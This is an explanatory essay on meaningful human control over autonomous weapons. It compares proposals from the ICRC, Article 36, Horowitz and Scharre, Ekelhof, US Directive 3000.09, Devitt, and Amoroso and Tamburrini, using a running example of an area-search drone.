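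Boulanin and colleagues separate the ethics of results from the ethics of process. Results can count for or against using an autonomous weapon. An army may feel obliged to use one because it spares its own troops, while the civilians nearby care most about the risk to themselves. The ethics of process is about how people decide to use force. It requires human agency, meaning that the death follows from a person's intention in that situation. It also requires moral responsibility, so that someone can give reasons for the decision and others can challenge them. Both requirements express respect for the dignity of the people under attack, whether they are civilians or enemy soldiers.

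Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, told a CCW meeting in 2016 that letting machines determine when to use force against people reduces those people to objects. Boulanin and colleagues find two objections in his statement, that such a weapon equates a human life with data points and that it removes discretion. A soldier who may lawfully shoot an enemy can still decide not to, out of mercy or because it seems pointless, while the weapon fires when its sensor readings match a target profile. Programmers could set it to hold fire when it detects a white flag, but it still could not adapt to a situation they had not imagined.

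Boulanin and colleagues concede that relying on data raises a similar concern when a human attacks someone mainly because of a mobile phone signal. They also acknowledge that long-range weapons put physical distance between the attacker and the victim. They answer that the user of a long-range weapon still chooses a specific target, time and place, whereas an autonomous weapon weakens the connection between the user's choice and the death. They call this "cognitive distancing", and it grows with the hours or days between activation and strike.

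More awkwardly, the dignity argument covers more weapons than the proposed ban. A weapon that recognises and attacks a tank kills the crew without anyone deciding to do so at that moment. Boulanin and colleagues accept that similar concerns could extend to vehicles and buildings with people inside. A strict version of the argument would require a person to reason about every use of force, and would allow few autonomous weapons besides those that shoot at missiles, rockets and drones. The ICRC would allow autonomous attacks on tanks. Its boundary is easier to justify by law than by dignity alone, because a tank's legal status is stable and a soldier's is not.

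Article 36 gives a further reason to ban weapons that target people. Data sets reflect the racism, sexism and other discrimination in society, so software trained on them may misidentify some groups more often than others. The draft Article 36 was responding to suggested reviews to detect such bias, but Article 36 considers reviews too weak a safeguard when errors kill people.

### Three ways to keep control

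For weapons that the bans do not cover, Boulanin and colleagues distinguish three kinds of control. One is to restrict the weapon itself, for instance by limiting its targets, munitions, and time and area of operation, or by building in fail-safe mechanisms. A planner might, for example, list the schools and hospitals in an area as places the weapon must never strike.

People can also control the environment in which a weapon operates. A navy that switches on an air-defence system may declare an exclusion zone and warn civilian ships and aircraft by radio to stay out. On land, forces have put up fences and signs, but around minefields these did not protect civilians well enough, and in 1997 states agreed a treaty banning anti-personnel mines.

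The remaining kind is control through the interaction between people and the machine. The crew of an armoured vehicle, for instance, can turn off the system that shoots down incoming rockets if the circumstances make it dangerous to others. Such supervision takes more staff than one might expect. Boulanin and colleagues cite a formula by the robotics researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke:

people needed = vehicles + payloads + 1

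A payload is equipment that a vehicle carries. Even one drone with one payload would need three people, including a safety officer, whereas the area-search drone had one operator.

SIPRI and the ICRC tested these measures at a workshop in Stockholm in June 2019, using fictional missions on land, at sea and in the air. No single combination suited every mission, though Boulanin and colleagues concluded that most would need all three kinds of control. If an enemy is likely to jam the link, for example, the weapon needs a narrower range of targets and a dependable fail-safe to make up for the loss of supervision. In a few cases, a weapon that attacks only objects might not need supervision, if the other controls made it certain enough that no protected person was at risk. The limits can vary with the mission, but controls at the design stage cannot replace the user's judgement about a specific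 attack.

### What the person in control must know and do

Boulanin and colleagues regard a weapon as effectively autonomous if its operator approves whatever appears on the screen, even if it needs that approval to fire. Heather Roff, a researcher on war and technology, and Richard Moyes, managing partner of Article 36, start from the same concern in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2016). They take it as widely accepted that a machine should not apply force without any human control, and that pressing a "fire" button on a computer's cue, without understanding the situation, does not count as control.

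They propose four elements that together make control meaningful:

- The technology is predictable, reliable and transparent. If it malfunctions, it should degrade gradually and not fail catastrophically, and users should be able to find out why it acted as it did.
- The user has accurate information about the intended outcome, the technology and the place where it will operate.
- A person starts the process while that information is still relevant, and someone or something can intervene in time.
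- Identifiable people are accountable, including those in the organisations that produced the system.

The third element is less demanding than it sounds, because Roff and Moyes allow "timely" to mean anything from picoseconds to days and let another system intervene when events move too fast for a human. They want control before, during and after the use of force, starting with designers and ending with courts. But they insist that control during attacks be exercised at the tactical level, the lowest level at which someone has to make a legal judgement, so a general who approves a campaign does not control each attack within it just by approving it.

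Roff and Moyes worry that if an army could describe a week of strikes across a province as one attack, a single approval would cover them all, and the commander would know almost nothing about each. They would therefore forbid a weapon to move from one attack to the next without a human order. That appears stricter than the ICRC's approach, in which one activation can start several attacks. In practice, the difference depends on where one attack ends, and Roff and Moyes do not fix a distance or duration. They accept that one attack may include several uses of force against several objects, and they expect states to decide the limits politically.

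Roff and Moyes also think control matters because of how the law assigns blame. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, courts can hold commanders responsible for failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes only if the commanders had effective control over those subordinates. They argue that this framework can work for autonomous weapons if armies treat the weapons as tools under someone's control. If armies treat them as agents, it becomes unclear whom to hold responsible.

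### Defensive guns that already fire on their own

Guns such as Phalanx already shoot down missiles without anyone approving the shot, and few people object, which raises the question of why autonomous weapons would need new law. Supporters of a treaty reply that these guns are acceptable because they work within tight limits and under a crew's supervision. The ICRC regards its recommendations as consistent with this practice. In a working paper, the ICRC (2019) also says that civilian industry standards for factory robots, aircraft autopilots and self-driving cars set strict requirements for supervision or fail-safes, predictability and operating constraints.

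This answers the charge that a treaty would disarm ships on the open sea, but it is less convincing for a tank in a town. The tank's anti-rocket system fires at objects that are military by nature, but civilians may be in the street, and a strict rule against using autonomous weapons near them would require the crew to switch the system off. Negotiators would need an exception for such systems or a looser rule. Practice is also changing, as Stop Killer Robots acknowledges when it cites the deployment of autonomous weapons in Ukraine. The longer the talks last, the further a treaty would depart from what armed forces already do.

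### Human error

People also kill by mistake. On 3 July 1988, the US warship *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a passenger aircraft. Boulanin and colleagues cite this as an example of under-trust, in which operators ignore relevant information from an automated system or override it without good reason. They attribute two friendly-fire incidents with American Patriot air-defence batteries in 2003 to operators who could not grasp the situation quickly enough. They describe humans as bad supervisors of autonomous systems by default. If they are right, a treaty that requires supervision may rely on the weakest part of the system.

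Supporters can accept that people make mistakes. Boulanin and colleagues conclude from these failures that supervision should not be the only safeguard. If a drone can strike only tanks, and only in an area without civilians, a tired operator has fewer chances to make a fatal mistake. Supporters also value accountability, since a person who errs can explain the decision and face punishment. But accountability does not help the passengers of a destroyed aircraft, and it would be a poor reason to prefer humans if they made many more mistakes than machines. The incidents of 1988 and 2003 do not show whether humans make more mistakes than machines acting alone, because both involved crews working with highly automated air defences.

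### Weapons that might be more accurate

According to Boulanin and colleagues, some lawyers and engineers see the present difficulties as technical problems that designers may one day overcome, and expect users to need less control during an attack as weapons become more sophisticated. A permanent ban could then prevent armies from using a weapon that harms fewer civilians. For now, both schools accept controls on the weapon, on its environment and on how people interact with it, but they disagree about whether these are temporary precautions or lasting legal requirements.

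Treaty supporters reply that better target recognition does not settle whether an attack is proportionate, which remains a human judgement. Accurate software would still be useful under the proposed limits, because it could suggest targets to an operator or guide a missile to a tank that a soldier had chosen. The limits would mainly hinder missions where the communications link is broken or there is no time for a human decision, which could be a serious loss for an army under heavy jamming.

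The ICRC also has a historical reason for acting early. States banned certain exploding bullets in 1868 and blinding laser weapons in the 1990s before armies had used them widely. They first tried restricting anti-personnel mines, and turned to a ban only after the mines had done great harm. These cases show that early bans are possible, but a ban on autonomous weapons might rule out a more humane version of the weapon, which was not a risk with blinding lasers.

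If trials showed convincingly that an autonomous weapon killed far fewer civilians than soldiers did in the same kind of street fighting, people who oppose such weapons because their effects are unpredictable would have reason to reconsider. The result would not answer the objection based on dignity, but people who hold that objection would have to accept some additional civilian deaths in order to leave the decision to a human.

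## The case for human judgement exercised through command and testing

Treaty supporters want limits that no army could loosen on its own. Others think armed forces can already control autonomous weapons through the ordinary work of designing, testing, planning and commanding. By the time a weapon fires, people have decided what it is for, tested it on a range, trained its users, studied the target area and written rules of engagement. On this view, these steps together amount to human control, so nobody has to act at the moment of the strike.

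People judge best when they have time and information, and they usually have more of both at a headquarters the day before an attack than at a screen in the attack's last seconds. Boulanin and colleagues found that humans are, by default, bad at supervising autonomous systems. If so, an army may protect civilians better by deciding carefully in advance than by relying on a tired operator to veto an attack.

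### How people control weapons today

In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, Horowitz and Scharre (2015) argue that a definition of human control should fit the weapons that armies already use without controversy. Scharre led the Pentagon group that drafted the first US directive on autonomous weapons, according to the introduction to his commentary on the later version (Scharre 2023). Horowitz later directed the Pentagon office that handles the policy.

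They compare several kinds of attack and find that people exercise control at a different point in each.

| Attack | What people decide | What machines do |
|---|---|---|
| Planned airstrike on a fixed target | Lawyers, staff and commanders choose the target; the pilot carries out the mission | Sensors find the target, computers guide the bomb |
| Air combat beyond visual range | The pilot decides to fire, perhaps within seconds | Sensors supply all the information, the missile guides itself |
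| Soldiers storming a building | Commanders authorise the mission; each soldier decides whether to shoot | Little |
| Defence against incoming missiles | People set the rules, switch the system on and watch it | The system picks and engages each target |

They draw three components of meaningful human control from these cases. First, operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. Second, operators know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that their action is lawful. Third, designers and testers have made the weapon controllable, and its users have been properly trained. No single person needs to know everything. A pilot may rely on the staff who chose the target, and each of them is responsible for their own part.

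Horowitz and Scharre leave open whether meaningful human control is a new legal requirement or only a way of complying with existing law. Their test would keep "fire and forget" missiles lawful, although nobody can recall them after launch. A person who presses a button whenever a bulb lights up, without knowing why, would not count as exercising meaningful control. The test would also make testing and training part of the definition of control.

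Horowitz and Scharre wrote partly in reply to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of experts that wants limits on military robots. In 2014 ICRAC demanded that a commander have full awareness of the target area, be able to react to any change since the attack was planned, and have a means of aborting it quickly. Horowitz and Scharre object that almost no weapon in history would meet these requirements. Commanders have lacked a live view of the target since at least the catapult, and a thrown rock cannot be recalled.

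This is a good argument against ICRAC's wording, but the comparison with earlier projectiles is incomplete. Whoever throws a rock has picked the target, and the rock lands within seconds, while a loitering munition may fly for hours before it meets a target that its user has never seen. The history of projectiles shows that armies can accept a weapon they cannot recall, but not that they can accept one that also finds its own target much later. Horowitz and Scharre themselves see something new in autonomy, since a single failure could lead a weapon to attack many wrong targets.

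### Control spread over the targeting process

In *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019), Merel Ekelhof, a researcher on law and military targeting, describes control as spread across the process by which armed forces choose and attack targets. US and NATO doctrine divides this process into six phases. Commanders set objectives, staff develop and rank targets, and specialists match weapons to them. A commander then decides and assigns forces, a unit plans and carries out the mission, and analysts assess the result.

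Staff do much of the legal work for a planned airstrike before the pilot takes off. They check that the target is a military objective, estimate the civilian harm and may choose a smaller bomb or a night attack to reduce it. A rule that covered only the pilot's decisions would leave out most of the human judgement in the operation, and might lead people to credit the pilot with judgements others had made.

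Under Ekelhof's account, negotiators would ask which judgements people must make in each phase, and with what information, rather than whether an operator approves the shot. An army could then show that it controls an autonomous weapon by pointing to the officers who approved the target type, the area and the estimate of civilian harm.

When several people share control of a weapon, they also share responsibility for what it does. An analyst may pass on slightly outdated intelligence, a planner may approve a slightly oversized target area, and a tester may have tried the software on tractors unlike those in the target area. Each person has an excuse, but their combined errors kill civilians. Horowitz and Scharre's principle that people answer for their own part doesn't fully address this case unless one commander also answers for the whole operation.

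The account also depends on how much of each phase humans carry out, and that share may shrink. The US military revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without publishing it. According to a Bloomberg report in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the new text describes an expected move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. But if software develops the targets, estimates the harm and recommends the weapon, the early human judgements may become approvals of its output. For this reason, CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes that regulators treat the whole chain of targeting software as a weapon system, not just the drone at the end of it.

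### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The United States has written this approach into policy. The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on 25 January 2023, replacing a 2012 version. Its central rule requires weapon designs to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A separate rule requires the people who authorise, direct or operate the weapons to use appropriate care and obey the law of war and their rules of engagement.

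The directive's long glossary doesn't define "appropriate". In a white paper of August 2018, the US government called the term flexible because the appropriate level of human judgement can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of one weapon. The Congressional Research Service explains that human judgement here means human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and doesn't require manual control of it. For the area-search drone, the commander might satisfy the rule by studying the plain, marking the rectangle and choosing the 20 minutes.

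So the rule excludes very little by itself. Breaking Defense reported that Horowitz, speaking for the Pentagon in January 2023, told reporters the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" and doesn't cover science and technology work. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the legal, ethical and accountability problems of autonomous weapons. Defenders of the directive can answer that the limits come from its detailed duties, which are more demanding than its central phrase.

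### Testing, limits and the duty to stop

The Department of Defense requires every autonomous weapon to go through realistic tests against an adversary who adapts and takes countermeasures. Testers must look for emergent behaviour, meaning unplanned behaviour that appears when parts of a system interact. The tests must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as expected, and the standard rises with the harm that an unintended attack could do. A senior official oversees the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but the department's directive gives no figures for them.

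Its broad definition of failure covers malfunctions, coding errors, human error, poor interaction between people and machines, jamming, decoys and unanticipated situations on the battlefield. A drone that mistakes a convoy of refugees for armoured vehicles has therefore failed, even if its software works perfectly. "Minimizing" failure means reducing unintended attacks to an acceptable level while still achieving the mission, which doesn't require holding fire whenever there is doubt.

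Testing continues after the weapon enters service. If engineers change the software, testers must check that the change hasn't weakened critical safety features, and a new operating state may need tests of its own. The armed service that owns it must also watch for changes in the weapon's surroundings that call for more testing. Regional commanders may use a weapon only in ways consistent with its design, testing and approval. A commander who moved the area-search drone from the empty plain to inhabited farmland would have to show that the tests and the approval covered farmland.

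The directive sets operating limits for every autonomous weapon it covers. The weapon must complete its attacks within a time period, an area and other relevant constraints that are consistent with what the commander and operator intend. If it can't, it must end the attack or get further input from the operator before continuing. This is a fallback in the sense used for the drone.

The American rule sets no maximum period or area. A weapon could comply while operating for twenty minutes over 12 square kilometres or for three days over a province, provided that the commander intended those limits and the weapon stayed within them. The ICRC's proposal also lacks numbers, but it would require states to restrict duration and area to protect civilians. The American rule ties both to the commander's intention and leaves civilian protection to the law of war, testing and the review of each weapon.

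### Who must approve a weapon

Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter operational use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest US military officer, take part in both decisions. The third official is the under secretary for research for the first decision and the under secretary for acquisition for the second.

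At the first review, the reviewers check that the design allows human judgement, keeps to limits of time and area, and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. They also require a test plan and a preliminary legal review. By the second review, the services must have demonstrated the weapon, its controls and its training. The reviewers then check that monitoring is in place and that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it behaves in unintended ways.

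Several kinds of weapon skip the senior review:

- weapons that engage only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected
- supervised systems that defend bases, or ships and vehicles with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks, and that fire only at objects
- supervised systems that defend unmanned vehicles or vessels in the field, again only against objects
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force (such as jamming) against objects

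The area-search drone would need both approvals because it isn't defending a base or a vehicle, and "any tank on the plain" is a class of target rather than a specific group. The directive counts a particular formation of tanks as a specific group, but not a particular model of tank. If the operator had to select every target, the drone would be exempt from the review. It would lose that exemption as soon as engineers added a mode that let it strike targets she hadn't selected.

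Officials must review a system again if a later version has substantially different algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures that put it outside what they approved. This applies conditional autonomy at the level of the institution, because permission lapses when the conditions behind it change. The deputy secretary of defense may waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, but the waiver, as worded, does not cover the separate duties to test.

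Outsiders have had little chance to see how well any of this works. Human Rights Watch cites a 2019 finding by the Congressional Research Service that no weapon was known to have gone through the review set up in 2012. In January 2023 an official declined to say whether any had, because he couldn't comment on individual systems. Congress has since demanded yearly reports on the approval and deployment of such weapons, and notice of any waiver.

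The limited evidence on monitoring is not encouraging. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, surveyed officials from 10 military AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that three of the 10 didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. The survey concerned the Pentagon's guidelines on responsible AI, not Directive 3000.09. It covered 10 projects out of more than 300, some of them at an early stage and not all of them weapons. The finding still matters to the case for control across a weapon's whole life, which depends on someone monitoring the weapon after deployment.

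### The order to revise the directive

The provisions above are from the directive as it stood in January 2023. On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, or by about 3 September, and a review every year after that. The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI and attributes "undue bureaucracy" to earlier administrations. It also calls for AI systems to be reliable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action.

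A week later, US senator Gallego (2026) warned the defense secretary in a letter about the risks of a rapid update. He asked what would reduce those risks if a revision shortened testing or limited the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgement. His concern is central to the argument because an army that gives up control at the moment of attack, relying on thorough testing beforehand, can't then shorten the tests without losing control both before and during the attack.

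On 10 June, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill that would make the policy harder to change by putting the human-judgement rule and the review process into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would require every covered system to allow human supervision and include a way to intervene or terminate. The services would have to keep records of how a system selected its targets, and a central register would record failures and near misses.

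The 2023 directive already requires clear procedures for operators to deactivate a weapon's functions, and the ability to shut down deployed AI systems that behave in unintended ways. It can still allow an autonomous weapon that no operator supervises, usually after senior review, and the draft would be stricter about supervision. The draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. It would make the Pentagon's operational testing office responsible for ensuring that the weapons work against an adaptive enemy, but the Arms Control Association notes that the Pentagon's budget request would cut proposed funding for that office by two-thirds.

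### A separate claim about who decides

In treaty talks, Russia and Turkey have argued that states should choose their own forms of human control. Like the American approach, their position rejects a single rule for every weapon. But Russia and Turkey are concerned with who has the authority to decide where in a weapon's life people exercise control, while Horowitz, Scharre and Ekelhof are concerned with where people exercise it.

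A government can support control through command without supporting national discretion, or the reverse. It could insist on national choice and then order its own soldiers to approve every shot. It could instead accept a binding treaty that requires all parties to test their weapons realistically, limit each mission in time and area, and record who authorised it. The case for control through command gives reasons why these measures work. Outsiders can also check whether an army has taken them, whereas national discretion alone provides no standard to check against.

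### Advance control directives

The American rule depends on the commander's intent, which may exist only in the commander's head or in a few lines of an order. In *Meaningful Human Command* (2023), Kate Devitt, an Australian philosopher who works on military autonomy, proposes a way to make that intent explicit. Her proposal is based partly on the advance care directive, in which patients set out which treatments they would accept if they could no longer decide for themselves.

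With an advance control directive, people would deliberate before deployment about what a weapon may do in future circumstances, authorise those actions and accept responsibility for them. Devitt has in mind operations that unfold too fast for a human to follow, and operations so slow that nobody could stay alert and well informed throughout, such as a long watch by an underwater vehicle. She argues that in both cases real-time control may be a poor way to secure responsibility, and careful authorisation in advance may be better.

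Her title also suggests speaking of "command" rather than "control". "Control" brings to mind an operator steering or stopping a machine, while "command" refers to authority, intent and responsibility for the consequences. A general commands a division without controlling each rifle, but the comparison with autonomous weapons is limited because soldiers can understand an order's purpose and refuse an unlawful one.

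The drone's commander would have to write down before launch what should happen if smoke covers the plain, the link fails or more vehicles arrive. That could expose a gap while there was still time to fill it. It would also give investigators a record of what the commander had foreseen, which would make it harder to blame the machine.

The medical analogy is weaker in two respects. Patients decide about their own bodies, whereas a commander decides about other people who have not consented. Doctors and relatives can also interpret the document when a patient's situation doesn't match it, while a drone in an unforeseen situation can apply only the conditions its designers were able to express as measurements.

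### When the judgement is hours old

All these proposals rely on a judgement made before the attack, which may be out of date by the time the weapon strikes. Civilians may arrive, a unit may surrender, or an army may return a borrowed bus to civilian use. ICRAC tried to address this problem by demanding that commanders be able to react to changes since planning. Rejecting that demand as unrealistic leaves the problem unsolved.

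Supporters reply that limits on time and area keep the judgement fresh. A rough calculation shows why this has some force. Suppose that events which would make a strike wrong occur at random, on average once for every 120 square kilometres watched for an hour. (The rate is invented.) If A is the area in square kilometres and t the time in hours, the chance of at least one such event is

1 − e^(−A × t ÷ 120)

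For the drone's 12 square kilometres and 20 minutes, this comes to about 3 percent. It rises to 26 percent over three hours, and to 95 percent over three hours and ten times the area. Cutting either the time or the area lowers the percentage, so a commander who can't shorten a mission can reduce the area instead. The two limits also make the first judgement easier, because a staff can study a small area thoroughly.

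Real events are less orderly than the formula. Refugees tend to move when fighting starts, which is also when an army launches its drones. A commander may know of a planned ceasefire and schedule the mission to avoid it, or may not know about it at all. More importantly, the time limit starts at launch, but the judgement behind the mission may be much older. If the staff last looked at the farms ten hours before take-off, even a drone limited to a 20-minute flight is operating on information more than ten hours old. Time limits therefore also require a rule that someone checks the area again just before launch, and the directive doesn't state one in those terms.

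The duty to terminate or ask is meant to catch changes that happen anyway. If the drone detected half of all relevant changes and stopped every time, the 3 percent would fall to about 1.5 percent. But the rule works only for changes the weapon can measure, such as smoke, so it would miss a change like the ceasefire on the plain.

Defenders can point out that armies already accept judgements made well before a strike. A cruise missile may fly for an hour or more towards a building that planners approved the day before, and a school bus may park beside it in the meantime. The comparison is fair as far as the delay goes, but the missile's planners had one building to study and could find out when buses pass. Planners using a weapon that searches for targets must make the same assessment of every place where it might find one.

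The reply is therefore strongest for short missions over small areas where little moves, such as a stretch of open sea or a plain that is empty at launch. For longer missions over larger areas, an army has to add a safeguard that works during the flight. It could require the operator to renew permission every few minutes and let the permission lapse otherwise. That would keep the commander's judgement current, but only if the link works and the operator is paying attention.

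## The case for control that varies with the circumstances

Some researchers conclude that no single form of control suits every weapon, and that the form required should depend on what the weapon does, where it does it and how. The crew of a warship may have a few seconds to stop a missile over open water, so if a treaty required a person to choose every target, the ship's gun would fire too late. The area-search drone has 20 minutes to find a tank on farmland. If the treaty let every weapon fire unless someone objected, the drone could hit a tractor full of refugees before its operator had understood the picture.

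Amoroso, an international lawyer, and Tamburrini, a philosopher of science and technology, set out this view in detail in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, a 2019 report for ICRAC, and revised it in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021). *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence* (van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass, 2024) also treats control as a matter of degree that can vary with the setting and with the competence of the people and machines available. Treaty negotiators express a related idea in the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

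### What human control is for

Amoroso and Tamburrini begin with three purposes of human control. A person should be able to stop a malfunction from turning into an attack on civilians or causing excessive harm. If an attack breaks the law, someone should meet the legal conditions for responsibility. And a person should make the decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property, including those of enemy soldiers. A form of control is acceptable only if it serves all three.

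Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that human control can still serve its safety purpose when a weapon recognises targets better than soldiers do, because people and software make different kinds of mistake. In tests designed to fool image-recognition programs, some took school buses for ostriches, an error that no soldier would make. As an example with invented figures, suppose the software wrongly identifies one vehicle in 1,000 as a tank, and a checker notices nine out of ten of these mistakes. The weapon would then attack only one vehicle in 10,000 by mistake, even if the checker working alone would err once in 100. The benefit disappears if the checker trusts the software and stops looking.

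### Why one formula does not fit every weapon

The Dutch government has argued for a "wider loop", in which commanders exercise control when they plan an attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini accept that this can work for deliberate targeting, in which the staff have located the objectives beforehand. It is much less useful for dynamic targeting, the pursuit of targets that turn up during the mission, because planners know least about those. After launch, the state still has a duty of care towards civilians, but none of its agents can act on it.

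A ban on all autonomy would be too broad. It would cover Phalanx, Israel's Iron Dome and Germany's MANTIS, defensive systems that shoot down missiles, rockets or shells and whose lawfulness has caused little dispute. Supervision by an operator with a veto would not suit every weapon either, because as offensive weapons become faster, the operator would increasingly be watching decisions that no human could follow.

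### Levels, rules and a strict default

The proposal uses the five levels that Amoroso and Tamburrini adapted from Noel Sharkey, and specifies when each is acceptable.

| Level | Division of work | When an army may use it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A human selects the target and starts the attack | By default |
| 2 | A program suggests several targets and a human chooses | By default |
| 3 | A program selects a target and a human must approve it | By agreed exception: planned attacks on known targets, or attacks on people and crewed vehicles where there are no civilians or civilian objects |
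| 4 | A program attacks unless a human aborts | By agreed exception: defence against objects such as incoming missiles |
| 5 | A program works from goals that people set before launch | Never |

An "if-then" rule connects each exception to a level, and its "if" part describes three kinds of property. "What" properties include whether the mission is defensive, whether planners know the target in advance, and whether people are inside it. "Where" properties include how changeable the surroundings are and whether civilians, friendly troops or the enemy's own autonomous systems are present. "How" properties are capabilities that make the weapon harder to predict, such as loitering, learned decision-making or swarming, and always count in favour of levels 1 and 2.

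In one sample rule, if a weapon defends only against objects and its surroundings are sufficiently structured, an operator must supervise its choice of targets and be able to override it (level 4). The 2019 report at one point allowed this level for purely defensive weapons, and the 2021 article narrowed it to defence against objects.

States would have to agree on each exception for a specific type of weapon and use. Without agreement, or for a new weapon nobody had foreseen, levels 1 and 2 would apply. Amoroso and Tamburrini see this default as the main difference between their proposal and the ICRC's. Both proposals treat weapons differently according to their use, but the ICRC's bans two classes and restricts the rest, so an unforeseen weapon might fall outside the bans. On their reading of the ICRC's proposal, though, their own is slightly looser about attacks on people. A program could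 pick out a soldier in an empty desert if an operator first checked whether he was surrendering or wounded.

They also praise the first version of the US directive for matching the degree of control to the type of weapon, but object that senior officials could override its policy. A government can also rewrite its policy, so a weapon that fails a legal review one year may pass a later one. The US order of June 2026 to revise the directive shows that this concern is realistic.

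### The argument over exceptions

The case for exceptions is partly diplomatic. Military powers are unlikely to accept a treaty that would take away their ships' and bases' defences against missiles, but they might accept strict rules for other weapons if they could keep these defences. Amoroso and Tamburrini also argue on principle that stricter control adds little if a milder form still prevents unlawful harm, keeps someone accountable and leaves life-and-death decisions to people.

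Exceptions can multiply, though, because an army could call many weapons defensive and there is no obvious threshold for "sufficiently structured" surroundings. To limit this, states would have to notify one another of each exception they wanted and justify it. The 2019 report also mentions a proposal by the researchers Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann that armies record every engagement, so that a treaty organisation could request the records if it suspected illegal autonomous attacks.

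The strict default also has a political drawback. A new weapon stays at level 1 or 2 while states disagree about it, so any government can hold back a rival's weapon by withholding its agreement. Governments with the most advanced technology have the most to lose from such a rule.

Amoroso and Tamburrini distinguish between two kinds of "fire and forget" missile. In the first case, an operator identifies a line of enemy tanks and fires a salvo of missiles that divide the tanks among themselves. They place this at level 1 because the order is so specific, although it resembles level 5 in that no human assigns a tank to each missile. The second case is the British Brimstone missile, which has a mode in which it searches a marked box for a target. They believe this mode lacks a link between the operator's decision and the tank that the missile hits, and they would not allow an exception for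 it.

An earlier Brimstone had only this autonomous mode, which conflicted with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan. In 2007 the Royal Air Force asked for a modification that let a person select the target with a laser. Amoroso and Tamburrini take this as evidence that even the users of such weapons doubt whether autonomous attacks are acceptable. But those rules applied to one campaign, and the case could equally support an exception for using the autonomous mode against tanks in an empty desert.

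### The drone and the ship's gun

| Use | What | Where | How | Control required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The drone searches the plain | Attacks crewed vehicles that it finds during the flight | Farmland with civilian buildings and lorries | Searches for 20 minutes | Level 1 or 2 |
| The drone attacks a tank that the staff located before launch | Attacks a known crewed vehicle | The same farmland | Flies straight to the target | Level 3, if states agree |
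| The gun fires at missiles from the open sea | Defends against objects | Few other objects near the ship | Repeats a few set actions | Level 4, if states agree |
| The gun fires at crewed aircraft from a busy port | Defends against vehicles with people inside | Civilian aircraft and boats nearby | Repeats a few set actions | Level 1 or 2 |

The area-search drone now works at level 4, so its commander could not use it as designed. Engineers would have to change the software so that it marked the vehicles it found and the operator chose among them. If jamming cut the link, the drone could not attack.

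If there is only one tank on the plain, a program that suggests targets has only one to suggest, and choosing it looks much like approving it at level 3. To preserve the difference, the drone would have to show the operator every vehicle it had found, including the tractors and lorries, so that she could judge for herself which was a tank. The levels do not specify this, although it greatly affects what the operator learns.

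The gun could keep its automatic mode at sea. Its crew would still need training in its weaknesses and a display they could understand, but they would have no time to study an explanation in the seconds before a missile strikes. Amoroso and Tamburrini suggest a separate regime for such defences, including colours on the screen that show how closely an incoming object resembles a known projectile. If the ship entered a port under a civilian flight path, the exception would no longer cover the gun, and someone on board would have to notice this and change the mode.

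### Tracking

The five levels do not explain what makes a connection between a person and a machine count as control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, approach this question through the philosophy of free will. They start from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of when people are responsible for their own actions.

Fischer and Ravizza set two conditions. The process that leads to the action must respond to reasons, and it must be the person's own. Someone whose phobia keeps him indoors while a neighbour needs rescuing fails the first condition, because his fear overrides reasons he accepts. A person under hypnosis might fail the second. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin, however, has knowingly adopted a random process and is still responsible for the result. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend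 the theory by treating a weapon as part of the process through which people act.

The first condition becomes tracking, which requires the system's behaviour to change when the morally relevant facts, or people's reasons, change. They borrow the idea from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a belief counts as knowledge only if it would have been different had the facts been different. For the drone and the presence of civilians, this gives two requirements:

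- if civilians were near the target, the drone would hold fire
- if no civilians were near the target, the drone would not hold fire on their account

A drone that never fires meets the first requirement but not the second. Both must also hold across a wide range of situations. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that had learned to distinguish photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies, seemingly perfectly. Most of the wolves had been photographed in snow, and the program was responding to the snow, so it would have classified a husky in snow as a wolf.

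The "system" here includes operators, screens and radio links as well as the aircraft. If the operator recalls the drone because of a ceasefire, the whole system has responded, even though the aircraft could not detect the ceasefire. Tracking can therefore fail mid-flight if jamming cuts the link, even though nothing in the drone has broken.

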